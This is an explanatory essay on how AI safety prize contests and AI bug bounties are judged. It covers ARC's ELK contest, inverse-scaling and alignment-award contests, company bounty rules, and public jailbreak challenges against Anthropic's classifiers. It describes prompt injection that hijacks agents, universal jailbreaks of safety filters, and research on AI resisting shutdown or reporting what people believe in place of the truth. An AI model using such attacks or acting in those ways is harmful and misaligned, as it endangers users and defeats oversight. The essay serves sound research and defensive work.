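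Suppose the developers add a second component, called the reporter, which reads the AI's internal state and answers questions. They can train it only on cases where people know the right answer, and two very different reporters would do equally well on these. A "direct translator" puts the AI's internal state into words. A "human simulator" predicts what a person watching the camera would believe and gives that as its answer. Their answers differ only when something has fooled the person, which is when the owner most needs the truth. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), an essay for general readers, adds that a single labelling mistake in the training data would favour the human simulator, because it would repeat the mistake and the translator would not.

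ARC asked entrants for a training method that would produce the direct translator.

### The counterexample rule

ARC's researchers play a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a training method, and the breaker describes a possible situation in which it would produce a human simulator. The breaker does not have to show that the situation is likely. Holden Karnofsky, a member of ARC's board, defended this approach in *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*. He worried that people in such a young field could spend years on insights that only seemed important. If one conceivable failure is enough to rule out an idea, researchers can move on quickly.

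The Alignment Research Center (ARC) used the game to judge prize entries. Its *Prizes for ELK proposals* listed the known counterexamples and offered $5,000 for any proposal that survived them all, which meant the breaker would have to assume something new to defeat it. A proposal could win even if the breaker then succeeded. ARC offered $50,000 for an idea that its researchers had not considered, if it looked promising enough or took a new idea to break. If several people sent similar ideas, ARC could answer them all at once by publishing the idea with a counterexample, which later entrants also had to overcome.

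Sam Marks won with a proposal about continuity, which the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* explains with a series of robberies. In each one, a thief puts up a screen in front of the camera, showing a film of the diamond in its place. The screen takes a second to go up in the first attempt, half a second in the next, then a quarter, and so on. On the tenth attempt it goes up between two camera frames, and the viewer notices nothing. The vault is in nearly the same state as on the ninth attempt, so a direct translator would give almost the same answer. A human simulator would report a theft nine times and then report that the diamond was safe. The developers could therefore look for pairs of cases in which the AI's internal states are very close, and penalise the reporter if its answers are far apart.

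ARC's counterexample was an AI that stores its knowledge as something like a list of sentences. Adding the word "not" barely changes the list but can reverse its meaning. An honest translator would have to change its answer abruptly and incur the penalty, while a human simulator might not. ARC's researchers looked for a definition of continuity that avoided this problem but did not find one. Marks still received $20,000, the largest prize ARC paid.

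Another group of proposals shows where ARC drew the line between a prize and an honourable mention. Many entrants proposed rewarding a reporter for answers that were useful to a second AI. A reporter could score well without being honest by encoding information for the second AI in its choice of words. ARC thought this would almost always be possible, so proposals with this loophole earned at most $1,000. Some entrants closed it, for example by allowing only a few possible answers. To defeat their proposals, the breaker had to assume that the reporter could encode information in its answers about things people could not check. ARC counted that as a substantial new assumption and awarded these proposals prizes.

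To assess a method, the judges only had to decide whether they needed a new assumption to defeat it. That still took judgement, but they could do it without knowing whether the method would work in a real AI system.

### What ARC received

Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports 30 proposals from 25 people and awards totaling $70,000 to 8 people. The list of winners has only seven different names, because Jacob Hilton appears twice. Karnofsky would have won $15,000 but was ineligible as a board member.

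ARC received 197 proposals in total. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. About 16% of the proposals won a prize, but that isn't the share of useful ideas, because ARC was willing to pay for ideas it had already considered. It wanted to help people understand the problem well enough to start contributing.

No proposal solved the problem, and nobody won $50,000. The number and quality of the entries surprised ARC, and several contained tricks or counterexamples it had not seen before. But most entrants explored approaches ARC had also considered, and a few families of ideas covered about 90% of the submissions, which was more convergence than ARC had expected. This counts against the hope that strangers will bring varied ideas, though the entrants had all read the same report and the same advice on which directions looked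 promising.

In April 2022, Xu put the chance of finding a complete solution at about one in three. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), doubted that a solution would help much. According to *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, he expected a reporter to stop understanding the AI just when the AI's abilities suddenly grew. Someone who thinks a contest asks the wrong question has little to submit, because the judges are set up to compare answers to that question.

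ARC admitted that its standards had differed slightly between the two halves of the contest, that it had made many "fuzzy judgment calls", and that it had no time to correct errors. One entrant complained that ARC had matched a proposal with a counterexample that did not defeat it. An ARC researcher realised that they had been discussing a different submission by the same person only because the entrant kept arguing through a long exchange. The researcher agreed that the right one was more promising than the proposals ARC had grouped it with, and sketched a new counterexample without being sure it worked. Under the contest's rule, the proposal might have deserved a prize instead of its honourable mention.

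### A prize without a set question

Christiano had earlier helped judge a much looser contest, the AI Alignment Prize, which was open to technical, philosophical and strategic ideas about alignment and had no published test like ARC's. It received over 40 entries in the last two months of 2017, and six winners shared $15,000, three times the planned total (Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano, 2018, *Announcement*).

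Four of the six winners worked at MIRI or another institute, FRI. The other two, Alex Mennen and John Maxwell, had no affiliation and received $2,000 each. The judges said they were not fans of Maxwell's overall proposal but found the philosophical ideas behind it intriguing. A strict pass mark would have made it harder to reward part of an entry.

First prize went to a useful post by a professional researcher, Scott Garrabrant of MIRI. It classified the ways in which pursuing a stand-in for a goal can defeat the goal itself. The post had sat in his drafts for months, about 20% written, and he said he probably would not have finished it without the contest. He and another researcher later turned the ideas into a formal paper.

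Entries fell to 37 in the second round, 12 in the third and 10 in the fourth. In a later *Announcement*, Mowshowitz and Slepnev awarded $20,000 for the fourth round and closed the prize. Some readers said the winners' polished work had discouraged beginners, who felt they were competing with people already paid to do research. One complained that the judges were rewarding work that would have happened anyway. Vanessa Kosoy, another professional, disagreed in at least one case, saying that without the prize, the essay that won the third round would probably not have existed or would have appeared much later.

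One contest organiser said that the contest mainly took up time and that nobody would do good safety work just for a chance at $5,000. He came to think the money would be better spent on bringing people into the field. He argued that beginners need small, steady rewards for studying, while a contest offers them one chance at a large reward. A reader replied that researchers would plan around a prize only if they trusted it to continue, and that building this trust might take more than a year.

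Another reader looked through the winners and found none who worked full-time on something other than alignment. Alexander Turner supplied an exception. He had developed one winning idea in his spare time, perhaps 5 to 10 hours a week, while doing coursework and research on designing molecules. The contest encouraged him but did not discover him, since he had also used the idea in an application to the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research centre. When he shared first prize in the last round, CHAI (2019) announced him as a former intern.

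### Essays from newcomers

The AI Alignment Awards, which opened in late 2022, were meant for people who had never done alignment research. According to *Announcing AI Alignment Awards*, the organisers' first aim was to find people who could become researchers. They set two problems. One was goal misgeneralization, in which an AI keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal, and the other was how to design an AI that does not resist being switched off.

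Entrants had up to 500 words. If many people entered, students would screen the essays and pass the best to four senior judges. In an early version of the rules, an essay needed a score of 85 to advance. Judges gave a quarter of the marks for understanding the problem, half mostly for explaining how the proposal addressed it, and a quarter for explaining the proposal's limits. A student can judge an essay on these criteria without deciding whether the proposal would work.

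Some machine learning researchers objected to the judges. One skimmed the four judges' publication records and counted only one first-author paper at a leading machine learning conference. Another, Sam Bowman, warned that large prizes, subjective criteria and a panel from a small community would look "fishy" to established researchers, even if the decisions were fair. The organisers answered that few people had thought seriously about these problems, and that the contests were not mainly meant to attract established researchers. Two of the judges were first authors on the papers behind the contests. They were well qualified to recognise progress on the problems as they had defined them, but perhaps less likely to favour someone who rejected the definition.

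*Winners of AI Alignment Awards Research Contest* reports that the judges chose seven winners from 118 submissions, who received between $5,000 and $16,000 each. The announcement counts five honourable mentions but lists six recipients, one of them anonymous. Elliott Thornley won the largest prize for two theorems about the shutdown problem. They imply that, under certain conditions, a more useful AI will more often try to stop people from pressing its off switch or make them press it. Thornley proposed dropping one of the conditions and training an AI to have no preference about when it is shut down. Soares, one of the judges, called the work "a great start".

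Thane Ruthenis received $11,000 for an entry on goal misgeneralization. John Wentworth, one of the judges, wrote that the proposal was not particularly promising, as Ruthenis acknowledged, but that it showed an unusually strong grasp of part of the problem. The judges were looking for promising researchers, so they had reason to award it a prize even though it was unlikely to lead to a solution.

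Ruthenis was already known, though, having won a prize in ARC's contest. Another award went to a team of four for a paper on using language models to write tests for other models. One team member, Ethan Perez, took no money because he had advised the organisers. He had also helped run a contest himself.

### Entries that judges could run

Perez's contest, the Inverse Scaling Prize, ran from June to October 2022. Larger LLMs usually perform better, but the organisers wanted tasks on which they perform worse. In *Inverse Scaling* (2023), McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues describe how they judged the entries. Each entrant submitted at least 300 test questions with answers, an argument for why the task mattered, and a graph of results on OpenAI's GPT-3 models.

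The organisers then ran the questions on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind to catch entries that had found only a quirk of GPT-3. They also paid people to answer a sample of the questions from each winning task, because anyone could fake the effect by marking wrong answers as right. These people's answers matched the submitted ones at least 98% of the time. Seventeen volunteers helped review the entries. First-round entrants could use the results and comments to improve their entries for the second round.

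This procedure made the entrant's identity almost irrelevant. One winner entered anonymously as "The Floating Droid" with a task about judging bets. The prompt first gave examples in which every good bet had won and every bad bet had lost. The model then had to judge a bet whose outcome did not match its odds, such as a bad bet that won. Many larger models got this wrong more often than small ones, apparently because they judged the bet by its outcome.

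McKenzie and colleagues count 99 submissions, 50 in the first round and 49 in the second. The organisers' earlier posts give lower figures, with 43 for the first round in *Inverse Scaling Prize* and "over 80 unique submissions" in total in *Inverse Scaling Prize second round winners*. Eleven entries won third prizes of $5,000. The organisers awarded neither the $100,000 grand prize nor any of the five $20,000 second prizes, because no entry met the criteria. Running a dataset can show that a model fails, but people still have to decide whether the failure matters, and many tasks showed the effect without showing that it would have serious consequences in the real world.

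Other researchers soon used the winning datasets to test larger models. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) found that performance on six of the eleven tasks fell and then rose again as models grew. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 answered every question in the betting task correctly. The entrants had been right about the models the judges tested, but the trends did not reliably predict how later models would perform. McKenzie and colleagues concluded from this that researchers cannot safely assume a trend in small models will continue in large ones.

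### Finding people or finding answers

| | Entries | Main prizes | Total paid | Largest prize offered | Largest prize paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Alignment Prize, 2017–2018 | About 100 | 17 | $60,000 | No stated maximum | $7,500 |
| ARC's ELK contest, 2022 | 197 | 32 | $274,000 | $50,000 | $20,000 |
| Inverse Scaling Prize, 2022 | 99 | 11 | $55,000 | $100,000 | $5,000 |
| AI Alignment Awards, 2022–2023 | 118 | 7 | About $66,000 | $100,000 | $16,000 |

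Nobody won the largest advertised prize in any of the three later contests. Contests are often said to find talent more than solutions, and this result supports the part about solutions. The organisers had not expected much more. The AI Alignment Awards organisers told newcomers that they did not expect a full solution from them. The Inverse Scaling Prize did produce findings that other researchers could use, probably because its organisers asked for reproducible failures instead of a theory that would prevent them.

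The evidence that contests find talent is weaker. Karnofsky wrote that ARC's contest existed "mostly to find potential researcher hires", but the results list only the winners' names, not their affiliations or later jobs. Some of the winners had already won money in the AI Alignment Prize, including Maxwell and Abram Demski, who shared a first prize there with Garrabrant. Hilton later joined ARC, but he came from OpenAI, so ARC hardly needed a contest to find him. A better example may be Jan Betley, who received an honourable mention in the AI Alignment Awards. He later led the research that discovered emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general.

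Even Betley's case does not show that the contest made a difference, since someone good enough to win may enter the field anyway. To find out, organisers could compare how many entrants just above and just below the prize cutoff went on to do research. Encouragement probably has some effect. One early recipient of an ARC award, who had been on LessWrong for about a month, said it made them want to try harder.

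Some organisers want arguments rather than recruits. In 2023, Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety work, ran a contest for arguments that might change its views on when transformative AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be. It received 135 submissions. It also gave $75,000 to a forecasting institute for a report outside the contest, because it thought the report served the same purpose.

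Contests also miss people who never enter. Karnofsky said ARC worried that good candidates were ruling themselves out because they overestimated how much experience they needed. He expected most people who attempted the problem to spend more than half their time trying to understand the rules. The time this takes reduces the number of poor entries but favours people with free time and a technical background. One reader hesitated to start because they could only work in scattered hours over several weeks, and ARC had said it might close the contest early.

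None of these organisers reported how many hours they spent judging. At three hours per entry, the figure used in the earlier example, ARC would have needed 591 hours to judge its 197 proposals, or about 18 hours per prize. That is 15 weeks of full-time work for one person, and ARC had two people. The actual total may have been lower because many entries shared a counterexample. The Inverse Scaling Prize organisers used computers, paid workers and volunteers for much of the work, and the AI Alignment Awards organisers planned to use students.

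The organiser of the AI Alignment Prize came to prefer mentoring to prizes, but mentoring would not necessarily save experts any time. One commenter in the discussion of that prize argued that senior researchers who could mentor beginners were already the field's scarcest resource, and that paying them to mentor more would take time from their research.

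## What AI bug bounties accept, refuse and pay for

A bug bounty has no set closing date after which reviewers can stop reading, as a prize contest does, so the company has to limit the work in other ways. It does much of this before anyone reads a report, by excluding whole subjects and requiring reporters to demonstrate their claims. Some programmes admit only people the company has approved, and companies pay more for the flaws they most want to find. In the review inequality, requiring proof raises *p* and lowers *C*, while a price list gives outsiders a rough idea of the company's estimate of *V*.

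Someone who reads the rules and decides not to submit a report leaves no record, so reports that the rules wrongly exclude are even harder to find than those a reviewer wrongly rejects.

### OpenAI's security bounty

OpenAI opened its security bounty on Bugcrowd in April 2023. More than 4,500 researchers soon signed up, and by mid-June the company had accepted 50 vulnerabilities at an average of about $786 each, according to The Record's *ChatGPT’s maker has over 4,500 hackers looking for bugs*. By March 2026 it had rewarded 409 vulnerabilities, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*. The pace fell from about 25 a month in the first two months to about 11 a month afterwards. People may have found the easy bugs first, but these totals are not enough to show that.

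OpenAI's bug bounty pays for security bugs in the company's products and systems. Its 2024 terms excluded problems with the models themselves, under a warning in capital letters not to skim. These problems included jailbreaks, offensive answers, malicious code written on request, and hallucinations (things the model makes up). OpenAI explained that such issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" and often need substantial research. People could report them through a separate form but were not paid for doing so. OpenAI would consider such an issue for the bounty only if it could directly verify a security impact.

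One rule in those terms let reporters check a claim themselves. ChatGPT is designed to run Python code in a sandbox, an environment cut off from the rest of OpenAI's systems, but someone who saw it run code might think they had broken into a server. OpenAI therefore asked anyone who believed they had got outside the sandbox to include the output of a simple system command, and showed what that output looks like inside the sandbox. A reporter whose output matched could drop the claim before submitting it.

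OpenAI initially paid at most $20,000 for a vulnerability. It raised the maximum to $100,000 in 2025, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Offering $100K Bounties for Critical Vulnerabilities*. But DIGIT, a technology news site, found an average payment of $590.95 over three months in early 2026, less than the average in 2023.

In November 2026 OpenAI raised its ordinary rewards too. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that, measured at the middle of each range, rewards for findings of medium severity or above rose on average to more than four times their old level. A critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT can now earn up to $30,000, and an exceptional one up to $100,000 before bonuses. OpenAI pays more for a high-quality report because a reliable demonstration isolates the bug and helps engineers fix it. It also pays loyalty bonuses,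 which favour people who have a record with the company.

The best evidence on the effect of higher rewards comes from Google's main security bounty, which roughly tripled its top rewards in July 2024. Wang and colleagues found that it then received about 13 more bugs a month, a rise of 37%, though they could not establish that the higher rewards caused the increase. They found stronger evidence of an increase in high-value bugs. The number of new researchers did not rise, but a few of those who joined were unusually productive. Higher rewards thus seem to improve the quality of reports more than they increase the number, at least among people who hunt for bugs deliberately. They probably matter less to an amateur who notices something odd while using a chatbot.

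### The Safety Bug Bounty

In March 2026 OpenAI opened a second public programme for problems that could cause real harm but don't count as security vulnerabilities. It covers three areas (OpenAI, 2026).

The largest area covers AI agents that act for a user, for example by browsing websites. An attacker may hijack an agent by prompt injection, which means planting text that the agent wrongly obeys as an instruction. OpenAI pays for reports of planted text that can make a victim's agent do something harmful or leak private information. It also accepts reports of agents that take forbidden actions on OpenAI's website at scale, or that do other harmful things, if the reporter shows that the harm is plausible and material.

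The programme's second area is proprietary information, including model outputs that reveal confidential information about how OpenAI's models reason. The third is account integrity, which covers ways to evade a ban, bypass controls on automated use or manipulate the signals OpenAI uses to decide which accounts to trust.

A prompt injection must work at least half the time. Google's experience shows why a company would want such a rule. When its staff fail to reproduce a report, they cannot tell whether they are doing something wrong, the report is mistaken, or the behaviour happens only once in a hundred tries (Brown and Jaycox, 2024, *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*). A clear screen recording may not settle the question. An attack that works half the time is much easier to confirm, since five attempts give a 97% chance of seeing it at least once.

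The rule limits the work of checking reports, but it is a poor guide to harm. If 1,000 agents read a web page where an attacker has planted text, an attack that works 10% of the time would hijack about 100 of them and still fall far below OpenAI's threshold. Luck also affects whether a report near the threshold qualifies. If an attack works exactly half the time and a reviewer tries it ten times, there is a 38% chance that it succeeds fewer than five times. OpenAI does not say in its announcement how many attempts its reviewers make.

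Jailbreaks remain out of scope. OpenAI's examples are getting a model to use rude language or to return information that anyone could easily find with a search engine. OpenAI may still consider a flaw outside the three areas, case by case, if it creates a direct path to user harm and the reporter can suggest discrete steps to fix it. The requirement to suggest a fix excludes much of what outsiders observe. For example, a user might carefully document a model flattering vulnerable people into bad decisions, which is plainly a path to harm, but have no discrete fix to suggest.

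The safety and security teams triage reports together and can pass a report from one programme to the other, depending on its scope and which team owns the problem, so reporters don't lose a valid finding by choosing the wrong form. A way round an account suspension is a safety issue, while access to data or features beyond the user's permissions is a security issue, even if both started with tampering with an account. Rerouting could change what reporters earn, since the top safety reward is $7,500, according to SecurityWeek, far below the top security reward.

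A few days after the launch, DIGIT found that OpenAI had rewarded two safety reports, at an average of $500. The security bounty had rewarded 417 reports by then. Both figures cover only rewarded reports, so acceptance rates can't be calculated from them.

### Paying for jailbreaks in private

Google has given the fullest explanation of why companies refuse jailbreak reports. Brown and Jaycox give three reasons. A jailbreak usually affects only the session of the person who uses it, so its impact on other people is hard to judge. Google pays the first person to report a bug, but it is hard to tell whether two jailbreaks are the same. Any model may also have infinitely many jailbreaks, which would make it impossible to fix them all.

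Anthropic's standing *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays for only one kind of finding, a novel universal jailbreak, which is a single technique that works across a wide range of forbidden questions. The reward is up to $35,000. The technique has to get past Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic's system for blocking specified kinds of dangerous content, and produce detailed answers to a fixed set of harmful biological questions. Anthropic shows the questions only to participants it has accepted.

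Because everyone tries to get answers to the same questions, Anthropic can compare the harm from one report with the harm from another. Requiring jailbreaks to be universal also rules out the many tricks that work on only one question. Duplicates are still a problem because Anthropic pays only for novel techniques, but its rules do not define how different a technique must be to count as new.

Anthropic grades the answers for detail and accuracy with an internal rubric, and awards money on a sliding scale at its sole discretion. A participant therefore has much less basis for disputing a grade than an entrant in ARC's contest had. But Anthropic has a good reason to keep the rubric private, because publishing it would reveal what a complete answer to a dangerous biological question contains.

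People apply through an online form, and Anthropic reviews applications as they arrive. Participants get free access to a copy of its latest model and safeguards for authorised testing. The programme grew out of an invitation-only bounty in May 2025, with a top reward of $25,000. Anthropic (2025) said then that it limited entry to give timely feedback, and asked for experienced red teamers (people who test systems by trying to make them fail) or others with proven skill at finding jailbreaks. Anthropic was limiting entry to control the number of reports, much as LessWrong uses its review of first posts.

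Participants in Anthropic's programme must sign a non-disclosure agreement. They may say that the programme exists and that they take part in it. They need permission to disclose any jailbreak they find, even after Anthropic has dealt with it, or to reveal the questions, details of the safeguards or other participants' names. Anthropic may use and publish what they submit indefinitely.

OpenAI now has a similar programme, although its public one excludes jailbreaks. It had occasionally run private campaigns on biological risks, and in July 2026 it made one permanent. OpenAI (2026) doubled the reward to $50,000 for a universal jailbreak that defeats the biosafety challenge it sets, and may give smaller awards for partial success. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and those OpenAI accepts sign a non-disclosure agreement.

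An amateur who finds a serious jailbreak can be paid for it but must apply first, usually with little experience to list on the form. Anthropic made one allowance for people outside its programme in May 2025, when it began to accept reports from anyone who had found universal jailbreaks for biological threats on social media or other public sites.

### Google's and Microsoft's rules

Google extended its bounty to generative AI in 2023. It excluded harms that people could already cause with other tools, such as getting a harmful answer already available online (Google, 2023). Reviewers therefore have to judge what the AI has added, not how alarming the answer looks.

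In the first year or so, Google received over 140 reports about its generative AI products. Brown and Jaycox write that about one in six led product teams to make changes, and that Google paid more than $50,000. The rate was similar across its other bounties. Google's rate is well above the 6% of submissions that Meta found valid in 2025, even though a report can be valid without leading to any change. But the two companies count different things, and Google received so few reports that a handful of good ones would noticeably change its rate.

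In October 2025 Google launched a separate bug bounty programme for its AI products, with rewards of up to $20,000. According to Briefly's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, it accepts attacks that steal data or model parameters, make lasting changes to a victim's AI environment, act without the user's approval or unlock features without permission. It excludes jailbreaks, alignment problems and prompt injections that only affect content. Before the launch, bug hunters had already earned more than $430,000 for flaws in Google's AI products.

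Microsoft pays $250 to $30,000 for flaws in Copilot, its AI assistant, and says higher awards are possible. Its *Copilot Bounty Program* asks reporters to include the conversation's identification number and describe how an attacker would exploit the flaw. This partly addresses a problem that developers described to Longpre and colleagues, in which a report names a product but contains too little information to establish exactly what happened.

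How much Microsoft pays for a prompt injection depends on what the attacker gains. Its severity table rates an attack as critical if it steals another user's data without the victim clicking anything. If the victim has to click, the same theft is rated "important", one step lower. Microsoft normally pays nothing for an attack that affects only the attacker, or for getting Copilot to reveal its hidden instructions. The standard award for a critical manipulation of a model's responses is $8,000 with a high-quality report and $2,000 with a low-quality one. Microsoft pays up to $30,000 for a critical code injection, a much older kind of software flaw.

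Microsoft handles reports of harmful content differently. Reporters can use the same portal, where they select "AI derived harm", but Microsoft decides only whether to investigate. It considers how detailed the answer was, whether the information was already available and how the user interacted with the model. It gives these reports no severity rating, and they do not normally earn a bounty, even though its list of concerns includes election misinformation, self-harm, unfair treatment of protected groups and help with biological weapons.

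Microsoft also normally does not pay for a type of vulnerability that it already knows is widespread and is looking for a broad solution to. This avoids paying many people for one underlying problem, but it gives outsiders less reason to report new forms of it.

Microsoft's *Bounty Program Guidelines* of November 2026 let anyone aged 14 or over take part, except recent Microsoft staff, residents of countries under sanctions and a few other groups. A reporter who disagrees with a decision can ask for one re-review within 30 days. Microsoft may suspend people who send many reports that no human has checked, a rule aimed partly at machine-written submissions. It has sometimes restricted entry further, as in early 2026, when it limited one Copilot bounty to participants in a live hacking event.

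| Programme | Who may take part | Highest stated reward | Treatment of jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI security bounty | The public | $172,000 with bonuses | Excluded in the 2024 terms unless they had a verifiable security impact |
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | The public | $7,500 | Excluded |
| OpenAI Bio Bounty | Approved applicants | $50,000 | Universal ones that defeat a set biology challenge |
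| Anthropic model safety bounty | Approved applicants | $35,000 | Universal ones that answer set biology questions |
| Google AI bounty | The public | $20,000 | Excluded |
| Microsoft Copilot bounty | Most people aged 14 or over | $30,000, with more possible | Harmful content normally unpaid, but Microsoft may investigate |

### The rules at 264 companies

These companies have unusually detailed rules. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), at the University of Edinburgh, studied the wider industry in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*. They compiled a list of 264 companies from product lists in nine AI categories published by Gartner, a market research firm. They searched each company's website, the main bounty platforms and the web for a way to report vulnerabilities, and found 168 policies or contact points.

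Ninety-six companies, or 36%, had no public channel for reports. About 40% offered money for valid reports, and 16% had a formal policy without payment. The rest gave little more than an email address. Only 48 companies, or 18%, mentioned AI vulnerabilities.

Piao and colleagues broke the AI passages in those 48 policies into 422 pieces of text and classified them. Two of the researchers independently classified a sample of 100 and agreed closely. The team found 140 mentions of particular AI problems, each of which a company either accepted or excluded.

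| Problem | Accepted | Excluded | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaches of ordinary security goals, such as access to another customer's data | 29 | 3 | 91% |
| Model extraction, or copying a model by questioning it | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 | 14% |

The study's introduction gives a 17% acceptance rate for hallucination, but one acceptance out of seven is 14%. The numbers are so small that one more company accepting jailbreaks would have raised the jailbreak acceptance rate from 27% to 36%. The general pattern is more reliable than any single percentage. Companies usually accept reports of a breach of a familiar security rule, whatever part the AI played, and often refuse reports about what the model said.

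Outsiders can sometimes improve their chances of a full review by how they describe a bug. Suppose planted text makes an assistant reveal another customer's files. Someone who reports this as a jailbreak may get an automatic refusal, while someone who reports it as unauthorised access to data has a good chance of a full review. Experienced bug hunters are more likely to know which description to use.

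Piao and colleagues sorted the companies into three types. They called 46 "proactive" for giving some guidance on AI problems, although 8 of these, including OpenAI at the time, only directed people to an unpaid channel. Another 115 were "silent", meaning they accepted vulnerability reports but their own policies did not mention AI, so a reporter had to guess whether AI problems were covered. A silent company may still fix such problems. The coding tool Cursor, for example, had no AI policy but fixed a prompt injection flaw that let attackers run code.

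The last 103 companies were "restrictive", but only 7 of them explicitly refused AI reports. The other 96 had no channel for reports of any kind. Piao and colleagues think these may often be young firms that have not yet set one up. An outsider can't report an AI flaw to either kind of company, but one without a channel could solve much of the problem by publishing an email address.

The study also compared the policies with 320 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection that relies heavily on news reports. Discrimination and toxic content made up 26% of the incidents and misinformation 15%. Together these are 41%, although Piao and colleagues write that most public incidents concern content safety. Only 5% of the companies accepted reports about such problems.

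News reports probably exaggerate the mismatch, because a chatbot's offensive answer makes a better story than a security hole that a company has quietly fixed. Bounties are also most useful for problems a company would not otherwise hear about, and it would hear about a public scandal anyway. But somebody usually notices a content problem before it becomes a scandal, and most of these companies do not pay people to report such problems.

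### The dispute over scope and secrecy

Companies that refuse content reports argue that there is no single fault to repair. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* distinguish security vulnerabilities, which are loopholes that need fixing, from abuse risks, which are often part of how a useful feature works. Google does not want to disable such features, so it looks for protections against large-scale misuse. Piao and colleagues help the companies' case by pointing out that nobody expects a spell-checker to stop correcting the spelling in abusive messages.

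The companies studied also gave other reasons in their policies. Eight said the reports they excluded showed too little impact, seven said the model was behaving as expected, and five said the problem could not be reproduced reliably. Only two said they could not patch the problem, although this is the most discussed reason for excluding AI problems.

Critics reply that a company has more reason to learn how its product fails if it cannot fix the product directly. Piao and colleagues observe that these companies seem to be selling products they admit they can never directly fix, and cite earlier complaints that AI firms rely on "security through obscurity". Academics and bug hunters who contribute to Google's program consistently asked it to accept more, especially jailbreaks. In 2024, Google planned to give selected researchers grants to study some of the problems its bounty excluded.

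The endless supply of bad answers is a strong reason not to pay for each one, but there is little reason not to collect and count them. Piao and colleagues want companies to track reports of content problems through a dedicated channel and share enough data for outside researchers to study the harm. They do not ask companies to include these problems in their bounties. A bounty could also pay for patterns of bad answers, as the DEF CON judges did with their larger prize, but this would take much more staff time per participant.

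The published figures are too limited to show how much harm narrow rules do. Google's come from a programme that excluded jailbreaks, and Anthropic's programme page doesn't give the number of applicants, reports or awards. To test the critics' claim, someone would need to know how many people reported the same content problem through an unpaid form, and how long the company took to notice the repeated reports.

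Companies also differ in how long they expect people who report flaws to wait before publishing. Google pays only if it gets reasonable notice before publication, but it says "we buy bugs, not silence" and sometimes comments on researchers' drafts. Microsoft allows a general description once it has fixed the flaw, and asks people to wait another 30 days before publishing details that would help attackers. In 2024 OpenAI asked people to wait for its permission, which it aimed to give within 90 days. Anthropic's agreement has no date after which a participant may publish.

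Anthropic has more reason for secrecy than a company fixing an ordinary website bug. Participants in its bounty program look for ways to extract information about biological threats, and a technique that no longer works on Claude may still work on another company's model. This makes publishing the technique dangerous, though a private warning would be valuable to the other company. The agreement requires participants to get Anthropic's consent before telling another company that they think its model has the same weakness.

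## Jailbreak contests and communities

Most public bounties exclude jailbreaks, but several organisations have invited outsiders to spend days or weeks attacking a single safeguard. They want to find holes in it and measure how hard it is to break. Measuring that requires stricter rules than a bounty does. Everyone has to attack the same system and ask for the same forbidden information, and the organisers have to judge every answer by the same standard.

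### Anthropic's invited test

In 2024 Anthropic invited outsiders to attack Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by a prototype of its Constitutional Classifiers, which screen a model's inputs and outputs. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that 800 people applied. An older Claude model scored the written applications for effort, skill and ethics, and Anthropic invited 405 people, nearly all of them applicants. Of these, 183 became active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the filters blocked them at least three times.

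For two months, participants tried to get the model to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's figure of over 3,000 hours spent on this is the low end of an estimate based on usage logs and a survey of participants. The estimate itself was about 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417.

Software did most of the grading. A model without safeguards first answered each question, and another model turned those answers into a checklist of the information they had in common. A grader then counted how many of the items each participant's answer contained. An answer passed if its score was at least half the average for the model without safeguards. Participants learned which of their answers had passed and could resubmit once. They also had to supply their message IDs. If a report seemed to pass on two or more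 questions, Anthropic retrieved the original exchanges and graded them again, so nobody could win with an invented transcript.

Participants sent in 113 reports. The reviewers set aside 28, mostly because they were not applicable or dealt with the wrong subject. Nine reports passed on more than six questions, but none passed on all ten. When the researchers demanded as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report passed on more than five. One report at first seemed to be a universal jailbreak, but it succeeded because of a mistake in the software that connected the filters to the model. Sharma and colleagues did not count it against the filters, but concluded that developers should test this software too.

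The participants found more weaknesses in the grader than in the filters. Many high-scoring answers contained the expected terms but not enough context for anyone to act on them, so the number of partial successes is probably too high. On the other hand, participants earned their money once they reached half the unguarded model's detail and had little reason to look for anything worse. The prototype was also far too strict for customers, since it would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website.

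### The public demonstration

Anthropic then developed filters that increased refusals of ordinary requests by only 0.38 percentage points. From 3 to 10 February 2025, it let anyone attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by filters, apparently of this newer kind. The demonstration had eight levels, each with one question related to chemical weapons. An automatic grader compared each answer with one from an unguarded model and showed the participant whether the answer had passed.

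Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work. The same number of people passed the first level, so the count apparently leaves out anyone who tried but never passed a level.

Two days after the start, Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. Nobody passed them all in the first five days. On 9 February, The Decoder (2025) reported that one participant had done it, though without a universal jailbreak. Four entries had succeeded by the end. Valen Tagliabue was the first to pass every level, and a team of two, Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova, did it with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic judged Hunter Senft-Grupp's technique borderline, partly because it needed substantial changes for some questions. The fourth entry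 came from Andres Aldana. Anthropic paid $55,000 in all, $25,000 more than it had promised, so that all four would receive something.

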